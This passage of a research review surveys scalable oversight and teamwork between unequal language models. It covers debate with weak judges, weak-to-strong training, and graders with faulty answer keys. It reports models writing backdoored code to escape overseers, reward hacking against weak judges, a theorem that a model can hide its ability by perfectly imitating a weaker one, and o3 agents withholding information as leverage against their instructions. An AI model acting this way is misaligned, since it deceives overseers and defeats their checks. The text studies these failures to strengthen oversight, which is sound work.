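The slopes also matter when the capability gap doesn't change. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the model's is 2, and both gain 200 points of general capability, the model moves 200 points ahead in the game. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 24 percent, although the two are still equally capable. If the slopes were reversed, it would rise to 76 percent.

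In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because they more often wrote a flaw that worked. Among the flaws that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape the overseer's notice, so a steep slope need not mean that stronger models deceive better.

The success rate also depends on how high each side's line starts, which is why Debate and Wargames have similar slopes but very different success rates. In Backdoor Code the overseers started well ahead, and even the strongest adversaries barely won more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer has the advantage at equal capability and gains more from extra capability than the model it is checking.

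### When intermediate overseers help

If a 400-point gap is too wide, an overseer could check a model only 200 points ahead, and that model could then check the one at 400. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. With both slopes equal to 1 and n equal steps, it is

p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

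where G is the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final model, and D is the gap between their ratings in the game. The table gives the results for G = 400.

| Steps | D = 400 (percent) | D = 0 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 57.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 55.7 |

When D is 400, an overseer and a model of equal general capability are evenly matched in the game. The overseer therefore beats a model 200 points ahead of it 24 percent of the time. It has to win two such steps in a row, which happens with probability 0.24 × 0.24, or 5.8 percent. When D is 0, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over a model of equal capability, so it wins each step 76 percent of the time and both steps 57.7 percent of the time.

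Two steps are better than one only if the chance of success at each step is higher than the square root of the chance of success in a single step. The overseer doesn't meet this condition in the first case, where it needs more than 30 percent per step and has 24, but does in the second, where it needs more than 71 percent and has 76. A small advantage isn't enough. If the overseer is 100 points ahead at equal capability, so that D is 300, one step succeeds 15.1 percent of the time and two steps succeed 13.0 percent of the time.

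A larger gap in general capability can make oversight easier if the gap in the game stays the same. Suppose D is 400 but G is 1,200. A single step still succeeds only 9.1 percent of the time, but seven steps succeed 83 percent of the time. A model now needs 800 points more general capability than its overseer to match it in the game, so each short step strongly favours the overseer. In the four games, however, the estimated success rate generally fell as the general gap grew, because stronger models also tended to be further ahead in the game or no easier to beat.

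The formula assumes that a model that loses one game can be trusted to oversee the next. Catching a model once is little evidence of how it will behave as an overseer, so a chain could fail even if the overseer won every game. Engels and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They modelled each step as independent, although one mistake could make later ones more likely. The adversaries were instructed to deceive and had not learned to do so in training. Describing an escape in a story is different from carrying one out, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which answers people like. The percentages are therefore much less reliable than the point about slopes.

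### Weak judges and strong debaters

In that study's debates, models argued for answers to a fixed set of questions. Researchers have tested this kind of debate more closely than any other form of oversight, usually comparing it with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge for one answer. In many experiments the researchers assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on questions about a text that the judge could not read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, stronger models made judges less accurate because judges became more likely to agree with whatever the consultant said. But these judges lacked information as well as reasoning power, so a debater could help by quoting the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues,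 also in 2024, gave weak judges the same information as the debaters on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone and how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

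| Debater | Judge | Debater alone (percent) | Judge alone (percent) | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

The size of the gap doesn't explain these results, because the first two pairs have almost the same gap but debate helped only one of them. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish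 it as a rule.

The benefit came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism was enough. A critic can name an input that makes a program fail, or an example that a solution to a logic puzzle gets wrong, and the judge can then check the objection for itself.

Factual disputes are harder for a judge to check. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, and about half of these people began with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with a single consultant. Because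 the debate group started ten points lower, it finished only about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, and both were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Combining the votes of small groups of judges after a debate, with more weight for more confident members, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further improvement.

AI judges had mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. But models that start at 85 percent have less room to improve than people who start at 41. Carro and colleagues also told half the AI judges to hold a false belief, which lowered average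 accuracy to about 50 percent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and GPT-4o's by seven. The contrast between people and AI models is therefore less sharp than the title suggests.

An adversarial format such as debate may be too demanding for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which the two strong models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 percent on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The paper suggests that stronger judges can learn from the conflict, while weaker ones find it easier to check an agreed conclusion.

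### Judges who already believe the answer

An overseer usually knows that the model it is checking is right most of the time. This makes it reasonable to trust the model on any particular question, but it also makes the model's mistakes harder to notice. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of automation bias in decisions people make with AI, including medical diagnoses.

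Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time. All could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall.

The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Some of the original success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

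Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answers, a baseline that becomes harder to beat as models improve. Suppose a model answers 98 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. An overseer who catches every mistake but wrongly rejects 3 percent of the correct answers ends up with about 97 percent correct. The overseer has made the answers less accurate overall, though the checking may still be worthwhile when a single missed mistake would do serious harm.

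AI judges have a similar weakness. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about a topic, it chose the right answer only 13.1 percent of the time before a debate and 8.1 percent afterwards. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim about the result of an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the work itself. Telling the judge to ignore such claims is only a partial remedy, because it can also prevent useful corrections.

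### Training a strong model on weak judgements

Overseers also provide the feedback that stronger models learn from. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that a strong model could become more accurate than those labels. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. The strong model may already be able to do the task, so imperfect labels can be enough to show it which task to do.

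The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained on weak labels − weak model) / (trained on correct labels − weak model)

where each term is an accuracy. If the weak model scores 60 percent, the strong model scores 70 percent after training on its labels, and the same strong model would have scored 80 percent with correct labels, then PGR is 10/20, or 50 percent. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model only matched its supervisor, and a negative one means that it did worse. Calculating PGR requires the correct answers, which overseers don't have on the tasks where they most need this method.

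Later work found both successes and failures. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends the method to interactive tasks such as online shopping, and reports that strong models trained on a weak model's attempts consistently outperform the weak model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests the method when the weak model labels images unlike those it learned from. The strong model was less accurate than its weak supervisor for 11 of 19 types of image corruption.

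In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved more when its supervisor was the same size than when its supervisor had 1.5 billion. A smaller improvement doesn't necessarily mean a worse final model, because a stronger student may still reach a higher level under the same supervisor.

A weak judge can also give feedback during training by rewarding answers it judges correct. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the strong model learns to produce incorrect answers that the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

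With the judge alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Kenton and colleagues then had the model play a second role as a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions for much longer, and the model kept most of its gains. Its highest accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when an automatic checker gave the rewards. Debate therefore recovered

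(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45 percent

of the gap between the weak judge and the automatic checker. That is only about two percentage points of accuracy. The stability is more useful, because without correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

The strong model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge was even weaker, but letting the model reply to the critic in an extra round made up for this. In early tests without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge tended to believe. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

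Prover-estimator debate, which has stronger theoretical guarantees, has done worse in practice so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the two roles on questions about long texts. Training led either to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or to debates that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the models' size doesn't fully explain these failures, because ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium that the theorem assumes. But their experiments started with a model of only 1 billion parameters, so they don't show how a much larger model would behave.

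### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

Suppose a model and its overseer each get 10 percent of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1 percent of questions. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both will be wrong on 10 percent, and the overseer will never notice the model's errors. The capability gap is zero in both cases, so a single capability score can't show how well one model will oversee another.

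Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. This is a particular problem in a chain of overseers, since developers might build each one from its predecessor or train it on similar data. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model can also learn its supervisor's consistent mistakes more easily than random ones.

Using judges drawn from different models may help. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. After a debate, the judges in each panel discussed their views. During the discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in the diverse panels and fell slightly, from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, in the panels of copies. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, more often when they were right than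 when they were wrong. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy in either kind of panel.

### What passing a test shows

A test of a model also depends on what the evaluator can tell apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes each agent by how it groups its possible inputs, where two inputs share a group if the agent can't distinguish them. Agent B is at least as fine as agent A if B can distinguish every pair of inputs that A can.

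Consider an evaluator who can tell red wine from white but can't tell one red from another. An expert who recognises every grape can pass any test that this evaluator is able to grade, and can do so by answering only "red" or "white". The evaluator then has no way of knowing that the expert could have been more precise. Someone who can't tell red from white has to give the same answer to both, and will get one of them wrong. Mahran proves the general versions of these two statements:

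- If B is at least as fine as A, then B can pass every test that A can grade, provided that each question has an acceptable answer. B can also behave exactly like an agent that distinguishes only what A does.
- If B can't distinguish two inputs, and no answer is acceptable for both, then B fails on at least one of them.

A pass therefore establishes only a minimum for what the model can distinguish. A failure shows that the model can't distinguish some pair that the evaluator can, but only if the model is trying to pass. An evaluator that can make finer distinctions could certify a higher minimum. But no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model, even by asking more questions or encouraging the model to try harder.

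An evaluator who treats failures as a sign of concealment would be badly misled, because with enough questions every honest but weaker model would fail, while a model that hid its ability by perfectly imitating the evaluator would pass.

These are limits on what tests can prove, and they don't imply that actual models can imitate so well. To copy a weaker agent, a model needs information about how that agent behaves and the ability to work out the matching answers. The theorems show only that suitable answers exist. A system that can distinguish inputs also can't necessarily do a task with them, since a program that just repeats its input distinguishes all of them. Evidence from outside the model's control can also help. Mahran shows that an extra monitor adds something only if it can distinguish a pair of situations that the existing monitors confuse, which is another reason to prefer different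 overseers to more copies of the same one.

### When the model is right and the grader is wrong

Even a grader with an answer key can make mistakes, because the key may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, along with their solutions, from experts. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web.

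The model's score was lower at first. The researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. An automated review also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers changed the grading to accept the alternatives.

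The experts could recognise their mistakes once a different answer had led them to look, so they successfully checked a model that calculated more reliably than they did. But comparing answers exposes an error only when the answers differ. If an expert and a model had made the same mistake, the model would have received a point and nobody would have had a reason to check. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

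*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates three reasons a model may lose a point. The model may be wrong, the grader may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, or the question or reference solution may be faulty. As models approach perfect scores, the last two account for a growing share of apparent mistakes unless the test also improves.

Such an investigation takes expert time, and 50 problems are few compared with what AI models now produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human overseers well before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. Time is part of an overseer's computing budget, so a reviewer who could find a flaw in a day may miss it if a hundred other changes are waiting. Bodkin and colleagues found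 that the amount of new code in leading open-source AI projects had increased while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. As of October 2026, they knew of no documented case in which a leading AI company used scalable oversight methods such as debate in production.

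## Unequal language models working as partners

An overseer has to consider that the model it checks may be trying to deceive it. Two models that share a goal have no reason to deceive each other, so if they still work badly together, the cause must lie in how they reason, communicate or interpret their instructions. To find out whether a capability gap is the cause, researchers have to compare mixed pairs with matched pairs, in which each model works with a copy of itself. Otherwise, they could mistake a difficulty that any two models would have for an effect of the gap.

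### Mazes with half the map missing

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using mazes of 6 by 6 cells. Two agents each received a text map with about half of the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other however they liked for up to 50 turns, but both had to agree on a move before it counted. Another model then extracted their route from the conversation.

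The score measures progress towards the goal:

score = (a − b)/a

where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and b is the distance that remains from the last valid position. If the shortest path has 8 steps and the agents stop 2 steps short, they score 0.75. Reaching the goal scores 1, and ending up farther away than the start gives a negative score.

The researchers tested 32 models. Each model first solved mazes alone, sometimes with the complete map and sometimes with both half-maps. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did clearly worse when the same information came in two halves. Almost all of them did worse again when they worked with a copy of themselves.

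The drop in score from working alone to working in pairs varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4.1-mini could both solve the mazes alone, but two copies of o3 scored 0.88 together and two copies of gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.39. The gpt-4.1-mini pairs reached the goal in only 1 percent of mazes. Working in pairs doesn't always lower a model's score much. Two copies of gpt-5 scored 0.99, and their few failures came from grading software that couldn't parse how they wrote coordinates. Their score also dropped very little on larger mazes.

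Part of the drop may come from the experiment's design. A model working alone could review its solution before submitting it, while a pair had to commit to each move as it went. Conversation length is a less likely cause, because most conversations ended within 20 to 40 short messages and few failures came from running out of turns.

### An unstated convention

A conversation between two copies of grok-3 shows how partners can misunderstand each other without noticing. One agent gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the other read them as (column, row). Agreeing on the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) didn't reveal the problem, because those positions are the same in either order. But the first agent used (1,2) for an open cell in row 1, column 2, while its partner read it as row 2, column 1, which was a wall. The first agent also made a separate mistake by reporting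 a hidden cell as open.

The two grok-3 agents were equally capable and failed because their assumptions didn't match. The same was true of the agents in Mu and colleagues' experiments that wrongly assumed their partner reasoned one step less deeply. Those agents couldn't talk to each other, but the grok-3 agents could, and one sentence about the order of the coordinates would have solved the problem.

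When o3 opened a conversation, it usually took this kind of precaution. In one example, its first message set out a coordinate system, stated where it was, shared its map, asked for the missing cells and proposed a move. In the same role, gpt-4.1-mini explained what the symbols meant but didn't propose a coordinate system or clearly state where it was.

Davidson and colleagues had language models label a large sample of conversations from 53 matched and mixed pairs. The labels recorded whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them. Pairs that did more of these things scored higher on the mazes, with a correlation of 0.69. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for model strength and family, although some of the 0.69 correlation could arise because strong models are better at both establishing common ground and solving mazes.

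### What happens when the models differ

The table gives average scores for six mixed pairs and the corresponding matched pairs. The "stronger" model is the one that scored higher when paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger opens | Weaker opens | Two of the stronger | Two of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| gpt-5, gpt-5-nano | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
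| grok-3-mini, gpt-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| gemini-2.5-flash, gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| gemini-2.5-pro, gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| grok-3, gpt-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Mixed pairs usually scored lower than two copies of the stronger model, even though the stronger model could veto any bad move. A few mixed pairs scored slightly higher than two copies of either model, but the differences could be due to chance.

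Which model opened the conversation also mattered. When o3 opened with gpt-4.1-mini, the pair reached the goal in 52 percent of mazes, compared with 31 percent when gpt-4.1-mini opened. This was one of the larger effects among the 33 mixed pairs that Davidson and colleagues tested in both orders. Of those pairs, 25 did better when the stronger model opened. On average, having the stronger model open raised the score by about 0.07.

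The researchers attribute the effect to imitation. When gpt-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly copied its style. It still proposed a coordinate system, but it planned only the next few moves and no longer tried to establish the whole map. When o3 went first, gpt-4.1-mini adopted o3's coordinates. A strong model that goes second can therefore copy a weaker partner's habits.

These results show no general penalty for pairing unequal models, although the weaker partner still holds the team back. If inequality itself did harm, mixed pairs should score below the average of the two matched pairs. The o3 and gpt-4.1-mini pair averages 0.695 over the two orders, compared with 0.635 for the matched pairs. Across all 33 mixed pairs, the difference averages less than 0.01, and about half of the pairs score above the matched average.

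Some combinations worked badly, and the gap between partners doesn't explain which ones. Two copies of grok-3 and two copies of gpt-4.1-mini scored almost the same, but the mixed pair scored only 0.16 when gpt-4.1-mini opened. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did better with gemini-2.5-flash than with the stronger gemini-2.5-pro when the partner opened. Davidson and colleagues noticed that gemini-2.5-pro often wrote very short messages, which were enough for a copy of itself but not for a weaker partner. Many pairs had only about 50 attempts, so small differences between pairs are unreliable.

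### Paying only for the opening

Because the first message is important, Davidson and colleagues tried what they call relay inference. If a company's agent has to work with another company's agent that runs on a cheap model, the company could open the conversation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one to save money.

To test this, the researchers let o3 begin a maze with a weaker model. After 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns, they replaced o3 with another copy of the weaker model, which continued the conversation. In the two-turn version, o3 wrote only one message. It had seen only half of the map, so it could not have given its partner the full route.

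That one message substantially raised the scores of both weaker models tested, gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Davidson and colleagues report that relay inference closes much of the gap, which for gpt-4.1-mini is between 0.39 for two copies working without help and 0.77 when o3 opened and stayed throughout.

The researchers also tried the reverse, starting with two weak copies and then replacing one with o3. This was less effective, and it helped less the longer the weak models had been talking.

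Relay inference gives stronger evidence about the opening message than the correlation does, because the same weak models do the rest of the task. It suggests that the weak models could follow a shared coordinate system but often failed to set one up. However, o3 was the only strong model tested, and a maze can be unusually easy to continue once both agents describe it the same way.

### When a strong guide doesn't help

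In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported a case where a stronger partner seemed to make results worse. Their strong models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their weak ones were very small versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. In the mathematics and programming tasks, a guide outlined the solution and a solver completed it. In the delivery-route task, one agent proposed routes and the other checked them.

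| Task | Two strong | Strong guide, weak solver | Two weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (percent correct) | 79.0 | 45.0 | 52.0 |
| Short programs (percent correct) | 79.0 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Delivery routes (closeness to the best route, percent) | 83.0 | 65.0 | 69.3 |

Wang and colleagues argue that a strong model's detailed reasoning overloads a weak model, which then ignores, oversimplifies or misreads parts of the reasoning. Their example is a rectangle with a length of 8 cm and a width 3 cm less than that, so its area is 40 square centimetres. The weak solver answered 25 after receiving a clear plan from a strong guide. But a pair of weak models answered 64, which is even further from 40, so the example doesn't show that a guide matched to the solver's ability is better.

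The averages are not strong evidence either. The researchers used 50 mathematics, 50 programming and 20 routing problems. With so few mathematics problems, random variation could easily produce a difference of about six points between the two averages, and the observed difference was seven. The results also varied between models. On the mathematics problems, Qwen scored 58 percent with a copy of itself as guide, 46 percent with GPT-4o and 48 percent with Claude. Llama scored 46 percent with a copy of itself, 48 percent with GPT-4o and 38 percent with Claude.

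When each solver is considered separately, weak solvers did worse with a strong guide than with a copy of themselves in ten of the twelve comparisons, equally well in one, and better in one. These comparisons reuse the same problems and the same four models, so they are weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments would be.

The results also don't show whether a strong guide is worse than no guide. Wang and colleagues describe a baseline in which the weak models work alone, but the scores they report for it are identical to those for weak solvers with strong guides.

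They propose adjusting the guidance to how confused the weak model seems. Their software estimates this confusion from the wording and structure of the weak model's answer, then has the strong model give a brief correction, a general plan or detailed steps. This raised the average mathematics score from 45 to 64 percent, and adding examples of past successes raised it to 69 percent. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts, because the strong model also checks each answer and lets the weak model try again.

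Overload could explain why o3's opening message helped in the maze while detailed guidance did not help here. A solver can easily adopt a set of coordinates, but it has to understand an outline before completing it. The weak models in this study were also probably much less capable than gpt-4.1-mini. Testing the overload explanation would require giving the same weak model guidance of varying complexity with a fixed number of attempts.

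### A strong planner or a strong executor

If a team can afford only one strong model, it has to choose which role that model should take. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated smartphone. A main agent received a task, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, but could not use the apps itself. It had to break the task into parts and instruct other agents that operated the apps.

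The researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet as the strong model and Llama 4 Maverick as the weak one. Teams using only the weak model completed 8.5 percent of tasks, and teams using only the strong model completed 29.3 percent. The two mixed teams completed 16.2 and 18.3 percent.

It is unclear which mixed team did better. The higher score belongs to the team with a weak planner and strong executors in the results table, but to the team with a strong planner and weak executors in the text. The difference is only about three or four tasks out of 160, so the comparison would be inconclusive even if the table and text agreed.

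Both arrangements roughly doubled the weak team's score, so a strong model helped in either role. The mixed teams averaged 17.3 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for the two uniform teams, a difference within the uncertainty of the scores. As in the mazes, mixing strong and weak models did not clearly cause an additional loss. But this result comes from a single pair of models, and even the strong team failed most of the tasks.

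### Poor cooperation without a gap

Groups of identical models can also cooperate badly when cooperation should be easy. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could see who had each piece and ask for it. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

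The best policy is to request everything that is missing, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent that makes a request in one round can submit the task in the next, so ten agents can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204.

The researchers tested eight models five times each. They also ran versions in which software made every request for the agents, or answered every request for them. The table shows results for five of the models as percentages of the simple program's score.

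| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The o3 agents did almost perfectly when software answered requests for them, so they could request information and complete tasks. Without that help, they failed because they did not send information to one another. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had the opposite problem, doing well when software made requests for them but badly when they had to make their own.

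The agents' private notes help explain o3's results. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes for language about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found such language in 39 percent of o3's notes but none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game offered no benefit from bargaining. The o3 agents were equally capable and had the same instructions, but they treated a shared task as a negotiation.

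This explanation fits o3-mini less well. In the ordinary game, its agents answered about 95 percent of requests, and their notes contained almost no mention of withholding. Yet their score fell from 50 to 17 percent when software made the requests. The automatic requests may therefore have caused a new difficulty instead of revealing an unwillingness to help.

When o3 agents earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they sent, the group's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best policy instead raised it to 63. For GPT-5-mini, the explicit policy helped more than the bonus, raising output from 79 tasks to 157.

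Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, because the models' scores correlated at only 0.16 with their Chatbot Arena ratings. Eight models are too few to support a general conclusion, since the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which allows for a strong relationship in either direction. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini does show that a stronger model can do much worse than a weaker one from the same company, at least in this game.

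The experiment also shows why a poor result from a mixed team needs a matched comparison. Ten copies of o3 fail at this task with no gap in reasoning power between them, so the failure of a team of o3 and a weaker model would not be enough to show that the gap was the cause.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, and gpt-5's near-perfect maze scores suggest that some of the failures may disappear as models improve. Some later models still have trouble with more complicated tasks. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. The agents had different skills and possessions, could not see what the others saw, and coordinated by chat over 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, miners had to collect ore and coal for a smelter, who made iron bars for the smiths to turn into weapons.

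Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful of the four main models, completed 52 percent of the tasks. A single agent with all the roles and possessions completed 28.6 percent, so the team did better than one agent alone, unlike in the mazes. Part of the team's advantage is that it can take more actions per round, since each agent can take only one.

Teams completed 22.9 percent of tasks without communication and 60 percent when one agent could read every message and coordinate the rest. Each team ran on a single model, so these failures arose even without a capability gap. Shu and colleagues classified the communication errors in Gemini 3 Flash's games and found that the most common type was a message about something already settled. In one game, an agent asked a wizard whether it had the sticks for a staff that the wizard had already made.

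## Unequal language models bargaining with each other

When two models bargain over a price, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, whereas models that share a goal succeed or fail together. A difference in reasoning power can therefore cost one side money, and the loss falls on that side's principal, the person or company its agent acts for.

### A market run by agents

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

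The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, and only one determined what people actually exchanged. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50 percent chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The people, their belongings and their instructions were the same in every version, so the model was nearly the only thing that differed between them.

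For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12, or an eighth of the average price of $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. One buyer bought the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

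Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with, so some of Opus's price advantage may have come from finding keen buyers rather than from haggling. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold, or on their sale prices after accounting for the owners' higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they were trading with colleagues, so the effects could be different among strangers.

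### A disadvantage that people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not significant.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred the Opus market and 11 the Haiku one. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus market for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference.

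This is also a failure of oversight, because these people were the only check on the agents that acted for them. A seller could confirm that the agent had respected the minimum price, but could not tell from a sale at $38 that another agent would have got $65. There is no way to check from a price alone that it was the best available, as one can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. Participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, but they had bought and sold different things in each. In an ordinary market, an item sells only once, so its owner has no other price to compare.

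Many of these people could probably have bargained better than Haiku, so their failure doesn't show that a weaker reasoner can't certify a stronger one. They had nothing to compare their agent with, but they didn't necessarily lack ability. The practical effect is still serious, because someone who doesn't notice a poor agent has no reason to replace it.

### Capability, provider and patience

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a bargain between a manufacturer and a shop. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells to the public for $60. The two agents have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the shop's agent knows whether demand will be high or low.

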